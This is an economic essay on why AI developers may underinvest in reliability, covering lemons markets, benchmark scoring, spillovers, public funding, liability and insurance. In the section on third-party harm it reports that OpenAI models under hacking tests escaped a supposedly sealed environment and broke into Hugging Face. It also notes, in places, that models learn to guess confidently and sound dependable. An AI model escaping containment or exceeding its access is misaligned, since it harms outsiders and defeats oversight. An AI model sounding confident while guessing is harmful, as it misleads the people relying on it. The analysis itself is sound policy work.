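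However, the provider doesn't always invest less than the amount that maximizes industry profit. If its data is cheap enough, clients add none, and the provider alone determines how safe the product is. Its limited bargaining power still reduces its investment, but each client's wish to outdo its rivals makes safety more valuable in negotiations. With the same values of *m*, γ and φ, these effects cancel out exactly under per-token fees, so the provider invests the amount that maximizes industry profit. Under subscriptions, it invests slightly more.

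Tsoy also sketches an extension with several providers, in which competition lowers fees but does not change investment, because a rival's offer gives the client a better alternative without changing how much the client values additional safety. This argument is informal and requires some cost of switching between providers. The model also assumes that more data reliably improves safety. Reliability research is often a search for a method that may not exist, and the formula does not show how much of that research a provider would fund.

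### When buyers cannot see what they are buying

Tsoy's clients know how safe the provider's model is before they negotiate. Real buyers often don't, and the economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how this can ruin a market. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) retells his argument with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who expect an even chance of getting a good car will offer $2,000, but the owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Once buyers realise that only lemons are left, the price falls to $1,000.

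AI developers choose how reliable to make their models, and they may have less reason to improve them when buyers can't judge reliability. Suppose ten developers have equal market shares, and one could make its model more reliable for $40 per client, an improvement worth $100 to each client. If clients can't tell which developer made the improvement, they will pay at most $10 more for any model, the average gain across all ten. The developer would lose $30 per client, so it has no reason to make the improvement.

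A model's answers give buyers little help in telling which ones are right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of wrong answers in its tests contained no hedge. Models hedged more often when they were wrong, but 40% of unhedged answers were still wrong, compared with 64% of hedged ones. As a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, hedging scored 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a question left out necessary context, models usually either asked for it or answered as if nothing were missing. Only 27 of 471 attempted answers stated an assumption or pointed out the gap first. These error rates come from one set of test questions and don't show how often models err in everyday use.

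Reputation partly corrects the market failure because AI customers, unlike buyers of a particular used car, use the same product repeatedly and can switch if it disappoints them. If one agent fails on 1% of tasks and another on 0.1%, a client that runs 10,000 tasks a day on each would see about 100 failures from the first and 10 from the second. It could identify the better agent within a day, provided it recognised the failures. A customer who runs 20 tasks a month would learn much more slowly. Over a year, they would have a 9% chance of seeing no failures with the worse agent and a 79% chance with the better one, and by then the developers may have replaced both.

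A well-known supplier can also sell inferior products on its reputation. Anderson observes that managers often knowingly buy such products because choosing a familiar name protects their jobs if something goes wrong.

Independent testing would help if the tester worked for the buyer. Under the Orange Book, an early American standard for computer security, the government evaluated products that it would itself rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, vendors paid commercial laboratories and could look for the most lenient one. Anderson was involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations under the Common Criteria and found none of them satisfactory. Disputed cases are likely to be worse than average, but the incentive he describes, to look for a lenient evaluator, would apply equally to an AI developer that chooses and pays its own auditor.

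### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Buyers can also consult public benchmarks, but many of these favour models that guess when they don't know the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace such guesses to two stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns from a vast collection of text. It can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the resulting model to invent answers for at least 20% of birthdays.

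This part of the explanation is statistical, not economic. But in later training a model can learn to reply "I don't know", and most benchmarks discourage that by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 questions out of 100 and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If one replies "I don't know" to the other 40, it scores 60. If the other guesses, it scores 70 and makes 30 false statements on average. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

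Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.5, each error loses one point, so the guessing model's score falls to 40 and the cautious model's stays at 60. They want established benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a few separate tests for hallucination would have little influence beside the many that reward guessing.

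If a single developer released a more cautious model, it would drop in the rankings while rival models continued to guess. All developers might prefer better scoring, but none can introduce it across the industry alone. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, show what the scoring rewards but not how far it has influenced any developer's decisions. Developers can still train models to express uncertainty honestly, whatever the benchmarks reward, and the improvement in calibration since 2024 suggests that some do.

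Customers' preferences may add to the problem. Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and how models learn this preference. If paying customers share it, a developer can win them over by making its model sound dependable.

### Selling first and fixing later

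Software companies have long sold products with known faults to customers who couldn't easily judge them. Anderson describes their approach as "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He considers this rational in markets where a product becomes more valuable as more people adopt it and where switching is costly, because an early lead is hard to overcome. The argument applies less to AI models if clients can replace one with another, and many of Anthropic's large clients have no long-term contract.

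Early release is also more attractive if customers bear the losses. In Anderson's comparison of cash-machine fraud in several countries, American banks had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered much more fraud, even though they spent more on security than American banks. The American banks spent more effectively because they bore the losses themselves. An AI developer whose contracts leave all losses with the customer is in a similar position to the careless banks, although its customers may find it easier to leave.

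Releasing a faulty product can still be the right decision. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, model a software company that chooses when to release a product and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. A patch costs about the same to write for a thousand users as for a million, so the company has a reason to release early and fix the bugs once it has more customers. But they find that a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably because users gain more from early access than the monopolist can charge them for, so it has too little incentive to release early.

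A 2003 version of the paper by Arora and colleagues also models two competing firms. The firm whose product offers customers more value releases it earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs, and also spends more on patches. Bugs at launch therefore don't prove that the market has failed. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared flaws shared by different numbers of vendors and found that competition affected how long vendors took to patch them.

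Whether a developer should fix a fault before releasing a product depends on how much the fault would cost customers in the meantime. Suppose a product gives customers $10 million of benefits a month, but a fault costs them $2 million a month and takes three months to fix, whether or not the product is on sale. Releasing the product immediately produces a net benefit of $24 million over those three months. If the fault costs $12 million a month, immediate release produces a net loss of $6 million. A developer that earns $4 million a month from the product and pays $1 million in refunds would release it in both cases. Informed customers would refuse the product in the second case, but customers who can't see the fault might buy it.

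Fixing a problem after release is usually sensible when a chatbot misreads dates or an agent sometimes fails to open a file. Most customers use frontier models on servers that the developer or a cloud company runs, so a fix can reach all of them at once. Installed software has to be patched on each computer. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware struck more than 200,000 unpatched computers, two months after Microsoft had released the patch. Real use can also reveal faults that months of testing would miss.

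But some AI failures cause harm before anyone can respond. An agent may send a payment, publish private records or delete the only copy of a file. A confidently worded error in a contract may go unnoticed until a dispute years later. If thousands of companies rely on the same model, a rare fault can affect many of them before the developer finds its cause. Developers can't recall every copy of a model they have released for anyone to download. Inconsistency doesn't come from a single faulty line of code, so reducing it may require new training that also changes the model's behaviour elsewhere.

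Even a well-funded defender may also never catch up with deliberate attacks by patching one flaw at a time. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so the attacker's bug is probably still there. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but his assumptions imply the lower figures.)

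He also mentions a solution, which is to find a single fix that removes a large class of flaws. A new compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, might eliminate one common type of error everywhere. The AI equivalent would be a method that prevented a class of failures in any model, and finding it would be reliability research rather than product repair. Customers who reward a developer for fixing failures they have seen don't necessarily pay for that research.

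### Which kinds of reliability the market should supply

Customers should be able to get developers to fix failures that are frequent, easy to recognise and costly to the customer, such as code that doesn't run, bookings on the wrong date and agents that break when a tool times out. A large client can count such failures and switch to another developer, and the developer can often correct them after release. Rabanser and colleagues measured a decline in rule-breaking, such as wrong refunds. We would expect this decline if customers had such influence, but it could have had another cause.

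Consistency is a harder test of the argument. It has improved little, even though a business with many similar tasks can measure it and has good reason to pay for it. Customers' demand may not fully reach developers, as in Tsoy's model, or consistency may be difficult to improve.

The market is less likely to supply protection against rare but severe failures, because most customers will never see one and can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one that hasn't failed yet. It is also less likely to supply honest expressions of uncertainty when buyers prefer confident guesses or benchmarks reward them. A developer that invents a trustworthy way to prove that a model's error rate is below a certain limit could charge for it, at least until rivals learn to use the same method.

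## Why reliability findings can be a public good

The first premise of the underinvestment argument is that reliability research also benefits others besides the developer that does it. This premise applies best to findings that are close to public goods, which economists expect private firms to undersupply.

### Samuelson, Nelson and Arrow

Paul Samuelson gave the standard rule for public goods in 1954. Each buyer of an ordinary good, such as a chip, should buy more until the last one is worth only what it costs to make. Everyone shares the same unit of a public good, so society should fund it until the sum of everyone's marginal benefit (the gain from a little more) equals the marginal cost. Samuelson also saw that this is hard to achieve, because each beneficiary has a reason to understate what the good is worth to them and hope that others will pay.

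Suppose a verification method costs $100 million and is worth $30 million to each of five developers and $200 million to everyone else. A developer that funded it alone would lose $70 million, so none does. If the five split the cost equally, each would pay $20 million and come out $10 million ahead. Society as a whole, including the developers, would gain $250 million after the cost.

The five may still fail to agree. If one stays out, the other four pay $25 million each and net only $5 million each, while the fifth gains $30 million without paying. If two stay out, the remaining three would have to pay about $33 million each, which is more than each would gain, so they would drop the project. A contract that takes effect only when all five sign would solve this, if each believes the project will not go ahead otherwise.

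Even developers that cooperate stop funding research too early. Suppose extending the method to a new kind of agent would cost another $40 million, and would be worth $5 million to each of the five developers and $20 million to others. The total benefit is $45 million, so the extension is worth funding under Samuelson's rule. But the developers' joint benefit is only $25 million, so they turn it down.

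Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that basic research is especially prone to this problem because nobody can predict where its results will be useful. A company may discover something of great value to an industry it isn't in. Nelson expected companies with many product lines to fund more basic research, since they can use more of what they find. That weakens the case that frontier developers underinvest, because they sell the same general-purpose model to programmers, law firms and hospitals.

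In 1962, Kenneth Arrow argued that information is costly to produce but cheap to copy. Once it exists, the best policy is to let everyone use it for little more than the cost of passing it on, but then its producer can't recover the cost of producing it. Information is also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge its worth without seeing it, and once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay. Arrow added that research is risky and firms can't easily insure against failure, so they avoid some projects that would be worth the risk for society as a whole.

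### Findings, models and services

A developer's reliability work can produce a finding, a better model or a better service, and these differ in how easily others can use them.

| | Can many parties use it at once? | Can the developer keep others out? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding, such as a training method that improves calibration | Yes | Only by secrecy or a patent |
| Trained model | Yes, because it is a file that can be copied | Yes, by keeping the file on its own servers |
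| Service | No, because a chip's capacity is limited | Yes, by charging for access |

Only the findings from reliability work are close to a public good, so the public-good argument does not cover much of what a developer spends on making its own product dependable. For example, if a developer collects 50,000 examples of botched refunds and retrains its model on them, most of the benefit stays with that model and its customers.

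Rivals may also need time, skilled staff and computing power to use a finding. If each of the other four developers in the example had to spend $15 million adapting the verification method, it would be worth a net $15 million to each instead of $30 million, and the spillover to rivals would fall from $120 million to $60 million.

### What secrecy, lead time and patents protect

When Wesley Cohen, Nelson and John Walsh surveyed American manufacturers' research laboratories in 1994, managers generally considered secrecy and lead time (a head start over competitors) more effective than patents. Patents probably protect AI training methods even less well. American courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, including mathematical formulas on their own. An applicant must also describe the invention publicly, and it is hard to prove that a rival used it inside a private data centre.

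A head start over rivals may be enough to justify the investment. If the verification method earns its inventor $8 million a month until rivals copy it, the inventor recovers $100 million in twelve and a half months. The project is therefore attractive if rivals need two years to copy it, but not if they need only six months.

Secrecy gives a developer a reason to do the research but reduces the benefit to society. Suppose the developer could earn $120 million by keeping the method secret, and its customers and the public would gain another $60 million. It would fund the research, and society's net gain after the $100 million research cost would be $80 million, much less than the $250 million from sharing the method. If $90 million of the developer's earnings were profits taken from rivals, society would lose $10 million.

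### Do reliability findings leak more than capability findings?

Capability research also spills over. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. CSIS notes that public funding advanced machine learning, neural networks and computer vision before companies turned them into products.

Spillovers therefore lead developers to neglect reliability research more than other research only if developers capture a smaller share of its benefits. If a developer captures 40% of the benefit of capability research and 20% of the benefit of reliability research, it will fund capability projects worth at least 2.5 times their cost, but reliability projects only if they are worth at least five times their cost.

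Reliability findings may be harder to keep from rivals than capability findings, and the best reason to expect this is that verification has to be open to inspection. Customers can try a more capable model without knowing how the developer trained it, but trying an agent can't confirm that it deletes files without permission less than once in 100,000 tasks. Buyers, auditors and regulators need to see how the developer arrived at that figure, and rivals can usually learn what those groups are shown. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose speeding up AI verification technologies so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements, and a method that only one party understood would be of little use for that.

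Shared tests are also more valuable than private ones because they let buyers compare products. And some reliability findings cost almost nothing to apply. Any organisation that runs a benchmark could adopt the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, whereas a better recipe for a large training run is useful only to someone who can afford the run. But this difference matters little among frontier developers, since they can all afford such runs.

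However, capability findings can leak even when a developer tries to hide them. OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without publishing the training method, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) concludes that export controls and similar tools can buy time but may not contain AI permanently. Rivals learn what to work on just by seeing that a new capability is possible. A drop in rare failures is much harder to notice from outside, so rivals may be slower to copy whatever caused it.

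Developers can also keep reliability methods secret. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, could not find out whether developers had trained their models to be better calibrated. When companies do publish safety research, they may be giving away work they couldn't have sold anyway, or using it to attract researchers and improve their reputation. Publication is therefore weak evidence that such research is hard to keep secret.

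Reliability findings about verification and evaluation probably leak more than other findings, because their value depends on outsiders being able to examine them. It is doubtful that findings about training methods that improve calibration or robustness also leak more, because a developer can hide these methods as easily as any other training method.

### Measured spillovers across industry

Economists have measured how much of the benefit of research goes to others rather than the firm that pays for it, though not separately for reliability. The best-known estimate is from Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*. A rival's research can help a firm by giving it ideas or hurt it by taking its customers. To separate these effects, the three economists measured how close American firms were in technology, using the fields in which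 they held patents, and in products, using the markets in which they sold.

Suppose firm A has 80% of its patents in software and 20% in chips, while firm B has half in each. On the standard measure, their technological closeness is

(0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (√(0.8² + 0.2²) × √(0.5² + 0.5²)) ≈ 0.86

A closeness of 1 means identical patent shares, and 0 means no overlap. If firms A and B have a closeness of 0.86 and B has accumulated $100 million of research, B adds $86 million to the pool of outside research from which A might learn. Adding up these contributions gives each firm's exposure to others' ideas, and a similar calculation with sales gives its exposure to product rivals. The study then estimated how both kinds of exposure affected the firm's market value, patents and productivity.

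Firms in a promising field may all do more research and all prosper, even if none of them learns from the others. To rule out this explanation, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which altered the cost of research for reasons unrelated to a firm's prospects. They found that the gains from ideas spreading between firms outweighed the losses from rivals taking customers. The private return on research was about 21% and the social return about 55%. Smaller firms generated lower social returns because they tended to work in technological niches.

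*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) extended the data to 2015. It found that spillovers were about as large as in the mid-1980s, but the ratio of social to private returns on additional research had risen from 3 to 4. At a ratio of 4, a firm captures roughly a quarter of the benefit.

These are averages for research of all kinds, and frontier AI may differ in either direction. Developers work on similar technology, so they can easily learn from each other, but they also compete for the same customers. Strong competition makes capability research worth more to the developer than to society when much of the revenue it brings in is taken from rivals. Developers could then spend too much on capability relative to reliability even if both kinds of finding spread to rivals equally easily.

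### Total effort, the weakest link and the best shot

How much free riding matters depends on how the parties' efforts combine. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes cases in which reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the lowest effort or on the highest. Jhang-Li (2006), in lecture slides on Varian's model, writes the payoff to party *i* as *P*(*F*)*vᵢ* − *cᵢxᵢ*, where *xᵢ* is the party's effort, *cᵢ* is the cost of a unit of effort, *vᵢ* is what the party gains if the system works, and *P*(*F*) is the probability that the system works. With two parties, *F* is *x*₁ + *x*₂ in the first case, the smaller of *x*₁ and *x*₂ in the second, and the larger in the third.

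Suppose a working system is worth $30 million to a large developer and $10 million to a small one, each unit of effort costs either of them $1 million, and the probability of failure after *f* units is *e*⁻ᶠ. A developer working alone adds effort until another unit would reduce its expected loss by only $1 million. The large developer therefore stops when the probability of failure is 1/30, or 3.3%, and the small one stops at 1/10, or 10%.

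| What determines reliability | Probability of failure if each acts alone | Probability of failure that is best for both together |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Lowest effort (weakest link) | 10% at best | 5% |
| Highest effort (best shot) | 3.3% or 10% | 2.5% |

When the outcome depends on developers' total effort, the large developer does all the work and the small one free-rides. This applies to developers that pool failure reports or write test cases for a common benchmark.

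When overall reliability depends on the least reliable developer, a large developer gains nothing by trying harder than a small one. For example, if a payment passes through agents from several companies, an error by any of them sends the money to the wrong account. Publishing a better method does not help if the least reliable company fails to use it, so a minimum standard or help for that company would do more good.

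Discovering a new verification method is closest to the best-shot case, since a second team's identical discovery adds nothing. The table gives two figures because the large developer may do the work alone or wait for the small one to do a poorer job. The natural remedy is to pay one capable team, or a few that try different approaches, and let everyone use the result. Once the method exists, getting every developer to use it may become a weakest-link problem.

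Firms may also neglect to protect themselves if someone else's failure could harm them anyway. Brian Jackson of RAND, an American research organisation, cites earlier work on terrorism and infrastructure that found this problem and recommended business coalitions as a remedy.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. In 2012 its maintainers released a version with a missing length check. An attacker could send a short message, claim that it was much longer, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon discovered the flaw independently, and it became public as Heartbleed in April 2014. By then about half a million websites were vulnerable.

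Banks, shops and technology companies had relied on OpenSSL for years, but the project received only about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time worker. Any large user could have paid for a review of the code, but all the others would have benefited too. Within weeks of the disclosure of the Heartbleed bug, a group that included Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon pledged at least $100,000 a year each to support shared software, and some of that money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. The companies could evidently afford the work and organise it once they had seen the damage.

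More money would not necessarily have caught the bug. In February 2014 Apple, one of the world's richest companies, fixed a serious flaw in its own encryption code. A duplicated line had caused the flaw, which had gone unnoticed for more than a year.

A frontier model also has a wealthy owner that earns money from it, which OpenSSL never had. The comparison with OpenSSL fits models less well than it fits the tools and tests that developers share, such as the error-ridden airline tasks in τ-bench.

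### Grants, joint research and public laboratories

Grants suit research whose results anyone should be able to use. *VERITAS project could change the way scientists secure AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a three-year, $896,000 grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The project will train students, document the models and datasets that scientists use, and pilot a new job, the AI assurance engineer, at a supercomputing centre. Its main purpose is to spread good practice, which helps with weakest-link problems more than with the search for new methods. Of the NSF's AI funding examined in the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, about 6% a year went to robustness and about 2% each to interpretability and fairness.

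A government can also offer prizes. Jason Matheny of RAND told a congressional committee that prizes pay only for results and spare researchers the work of applying for grants. But they leave researchers with the risk that worried Arrow. If a project costs $60 million and has a 50% chance of winning a $100 million prize, the expected prize is only $50 million, so a firm should not enter. Prizes also require a clear test of success, which is hard to write for research whose outcome nobody can foresee.

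Joint research lets rivals share costs and avoid doing the same work twice. In 1987, 14 American chipmakers formed the Sematech consortium, funded by its members and by about $100 million a year from the federal government. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow later estimated that it led members to cut their overall research spending by roughly $300 million, which suggests they had been duplicating work. Frontier developers made a small start in 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with several charitable foundations, announced a fund of just over $10 million for outside research on AI safety. Insurers, who would save on claims, could also organise joint research. Antitrust law is an obstacle if officials suspect rivals of using such research to fix prices or slow competition. Jackson cites a list of policy options drawn up after the September 2001 attacks that includes both research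 subsidies and antitrust protection for collective action.

A public laboratory can do work that no developer would pay for and that customers would not trust a developer to do. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, now called CAISSI, receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It lacks a permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Unpublished findings may help officials, but other laboratories and developers can't build on them. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff now report informally to the White House, which critics fear could lead to altered or muted findings.

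Countries, like companies, can free-ride on each other. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes jointly build the technical capacity for AI verification. A more ambitious idea is an AI version of CERN, the European physics laboratory. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five different concepts behind such proposals and finds no consistent view of the organization's form or purpose.

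The sums under discussion vary enormously.

| Funding | Status | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| VERITAS grant | Awarded | About $0.3 million |
| CAISSI | Current budget | $10 million |
| CAISSI, according to the Institute for Progress | Proposed | At least $84 million |
| Neuro-symbolic AI, according to the New Lines Institute | Proposed | $300 million |

The Institute for Progress based its estimate on the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives the centre, and put the centre's budget at the time at $15 million. The New Lines Institute proposal would also have the centre convene a working group on evaluation to inform the spending. Much larger figures usually cover AI research as a whole. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024) compared roughly $3 billion a year of federal AI research with a national commission's target of $32 billion, but neither figure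 includes a breakdown for reliability. Even $300 million a year is less than 0.3% of the $109.1 billion that American firms invested in AI in 2024, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025).

### Would public money replace private money?

If developers would have done 40% of the work in a $1.5 billion public programme anyway, taxpayers pay $1.5 billion for $900 million of new research. Society has not lost the other $600 million, because the developers can spend what they save on something else. But they may spend it on capability, and the programme will achieve less than its budget suggests.

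Public money can also bid up wages without producing much more research. Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that government research spending had raised the wages of American scientists and engineers, and that ignoring this effect could make the spending look 30% to 50% more effective than it was. AI is particularly exposed to this problem because few people can do frontier research and developers already compete for them. A grant used to hire a researcher away from a developer's reliability team may produce no additional reliability research.

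The evidence on crowding out is mixed. Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed the research in 2000 and found that about a third of the studies reported public funding replacing private funding. More recently, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied government research spending across rich countries, much of it on defence, and found that a 10% increase raised privately funded research by 5% to 6%. Public projects can produce discoveries that companies then find worth developing.

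Whether public funding crowds out developers' own spending probably depends on what the government funds. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) supports a public agency partly because untrustworthy models drive away customers. But where that is true, developers already have a reason to fix their models, so public money is more likely to replace theirs. It is more likely to add to their spending when it pays for open verification methods and the upkeep of shared tests, provided the results are public.

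### How much would the research have to achieve?

Nobody can forecast the benefits of reliability research well enough for an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. RAND's *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (2026) therefore starts with the cost of a programme and calculates how much good it would have to do to be worth that cost. According to Society Speaks' page on it (2026), the report uses this method, called break-even analysis, to examine whether a major national investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

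In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Jackson cites estimates that it cost American firms more than $5 billion and the world about $13 billion. The update did not involve a frontier AI model, but a fault in a widely used agent could spread similarly. If the New Lines Institute's $1.5 billion programme reduced the chance of one such accident by 30 percentage points, it would pay for itself in avoided American losses alone. Counting losses worldwide, a reduction of about 12 points would be enough. An $84 million laboratory would cover its annual cost if it prevented one such accident in the United States every 60 years. These calculations leave out everyday errors, which would lower the required reduction, and the delay before research produces benefits, which would raise it.

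The research might not reach these thresholds, even though they are low enough to make public spending look attractive. A programme could spend $1.5 billion and find no usable method. The same money might also prevent more accidents if it were spent on better backups or slower software updates. An evaluation has to compare the programme's results with what developers and everyone else would have done without it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* (2026) on the returns to public research lists credible comparisons of this kind among the problems that current methods can only partly solve.

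## Harm to third parties, liability and insurance

A developer can underinvest in reliability even when none of its knowledge leaks to rivals, because its failures can harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a supposedly sealed environment, with their safeguards switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An injured customer can at least take its business elsewhere. But Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and so had little leverage, as CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) points out.

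Third-party harm is a cost that the developer doesn't pay, so it differs from a knowledge spillover, which is a benefit that the developer can't charge for. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million, saves the developer and its customers $4 million, and saves outsiders $30 million. The developer would decline it even if no rival could copy it. Grants don't change who bears the cost of the harm, so the usual remedy is to make the developer pay for it, most often through the courts. But liability doesn't fix spillovers, because a developer that paid for every accident its own models caused would still gain nothing when its research prevented a rival's accident.

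### When the damage exceeds what the firm owns

A court can't make a firm pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a safety measure costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 0.2% to 0.1%. It saves society an expected $100 million a year, twice its cost. But a firm worth $20 billion can lose at most $20 billion, so the measure saves the firm an expected $20 million a year. That is less than the measure costs, so the firm doesn't adopt it.

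The table shows the expected yearly saving from the same 0.1-point reduction for accidents of different sizes.

| Size of accident | Saving to society | Saving to a firm that can pay $20 billion | Saving to a firm that can pay $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $20 million | $200 million |

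Environmental law provides evidence of this effect. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to insure against costs they could otherwise escape through bankruptcy. After the rule took effect, small firms' environmental records improved substantially, and much of their production moved to larger firms with better records.

Trout also concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company, but that the sum might bankrupt many AI startups. His figures are from 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. They valued it at about $2 trillion when it listed in November 2026, and even before the listing its cash and short-term investments would have covered the $100 billion accident.

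A high valuation doesn't guarantee that victims could collect damages. Much of it reflects expected future profits, which a serious accident could wipe out, and suppliers with binding contracts would compete with victims for whatever was left. For the largest developers, the limit on what they can pay matters mainly in catastrophes costing hundreds of billions of dollars or more, such as a pandemic that began with a model's help. For a small company, it can matter at a few hundred million dollars.

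Trout expected judgment-proofness to be the main problem in frontier AI but concluded that other pressures matter at least as much, especially the race for market share. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash against an accident. Bankruptcy would cost owners their future profits, which can make them more careful than the simple model predicts. But if they think their company is more likely to fail by falling behind competitors than by causing an accident, they may take even less care. They also have less reason to prevent a disaster if they expect the government to rescue the company or look after the victims.

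### Proving cause and fault

Even a developer with enough money to pay for the harm it causes may never have to. Suppose it could cover the whole $100 billion, but victims would have only a 25% chance of winning in court. The $50 million measure would then save the developer an expected $25 million a year, so it would reject the measure, as the poorer firm did.

Victims have to show what caused the harm. If an agent sends a payment to the wrong account, the cause may be the model, a faulty tool or the instructions from the company that deployed the agent. An inconsistent agent may not repeat its error when an expert tries to reproduce it. The developer has the training records and the deployer knows how it set up the agent, but an outsider usually has neither kind of information. Some harms, like those from asbestos, also appear so long after the mistake that the company responsible may no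 longer exist.

Under a negligence rule, victims must also show that the defendant took too little care, and the AI industry has no settled standard for how much care is enough. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that UK claimants generally face this problem because UK law mostly doesn't treat AI as a product. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm whether or not it was careless.

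Contracts move much of the risk from developers to deployers. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A deployer that paid $2 million in that period and owes outsiders $100 million could therefore recover at most $2 million. The large developers promise to cover customers against intellectual-property claims, but not against claims for bodily injury, discrimination or defamation. Outsiders never agreed to these terms, so they can still sue the developer, though the deployer is often the easier target.

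It can be efficient for deployers to pay for harm to third parties, because they decide what an agent may do, and limiting its permissions may be the cheapest way to prevent an accident. They could also press developers for more reliable models, as customers do in Tsoy's model. But this pressure will be weak if deployers can't judge reliability. A small deployer may also itself lack the assets to pay damages.

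Third parties do sometimes get compensation from AI developers. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors. The authors could point to specific books, which made their case much easier to prove than a claim of harm from an unreliable answer.

### How insurance could put a price on unreliability

If the law required the $20 billion firm to insure against the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be $200 million a year, or $100 million once the firm adopted the safety measure. The measure would then save more than it cost. The firm wouldn't buy such a policy voluntarily, because its own expected loss without insurance is only $40 million a year.

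Insurance can also make firms less careful, since someone else pays for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard, and that this depends on several conditions:

- Insurers can observe how careful a client is, and reflect it in the premium or the terms of cover.
- Liability is clear and preferably strict. Otherwise it may be cheaper to fight claims than to prevent accidents, and some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who help clients keep damaging information hidden.
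- Policies are large enough to justify close attention. People in the industry told Trout that this tends to happen above about $100 million.
- Policies cover catastrophes, which standard ones largely exclude.
- Developers can't meet the requirement through an insurer that they own themselves.

He proposes that governments require a few frontier developers to insure against specified catastrophes for at least $2 billion each. His conversations with insurers suggest that few would offer much more than $500 million. Developers would therefore have to form a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders), or the government would have to make insurance companies share the risk through a joint insurer.

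Either arrangement could pay for shared research. Suppose a project costs $60 million and would reduce the expected claims against each of five developers by $20 million. No developer would fund it alone, nor would an insurer covering only one of them. A single insurer covering all five would save $100 million, so it would fund the project even though the findings were useful to everyone.

The American nuclear industry is the main precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators set up a body to inspect each other's plants. They also set up a mutual insurer that requires operators to belong to that body and takes its inspections into account when setting premiums. But the operators already had liability insurance from an investor-owned company before the accident. Trout takes this as a sign that mutual insurers work better. It could equally mean that insurance did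 little until a disaster frightened the industry. Federal regulators also contributed to the later improvement in safety.

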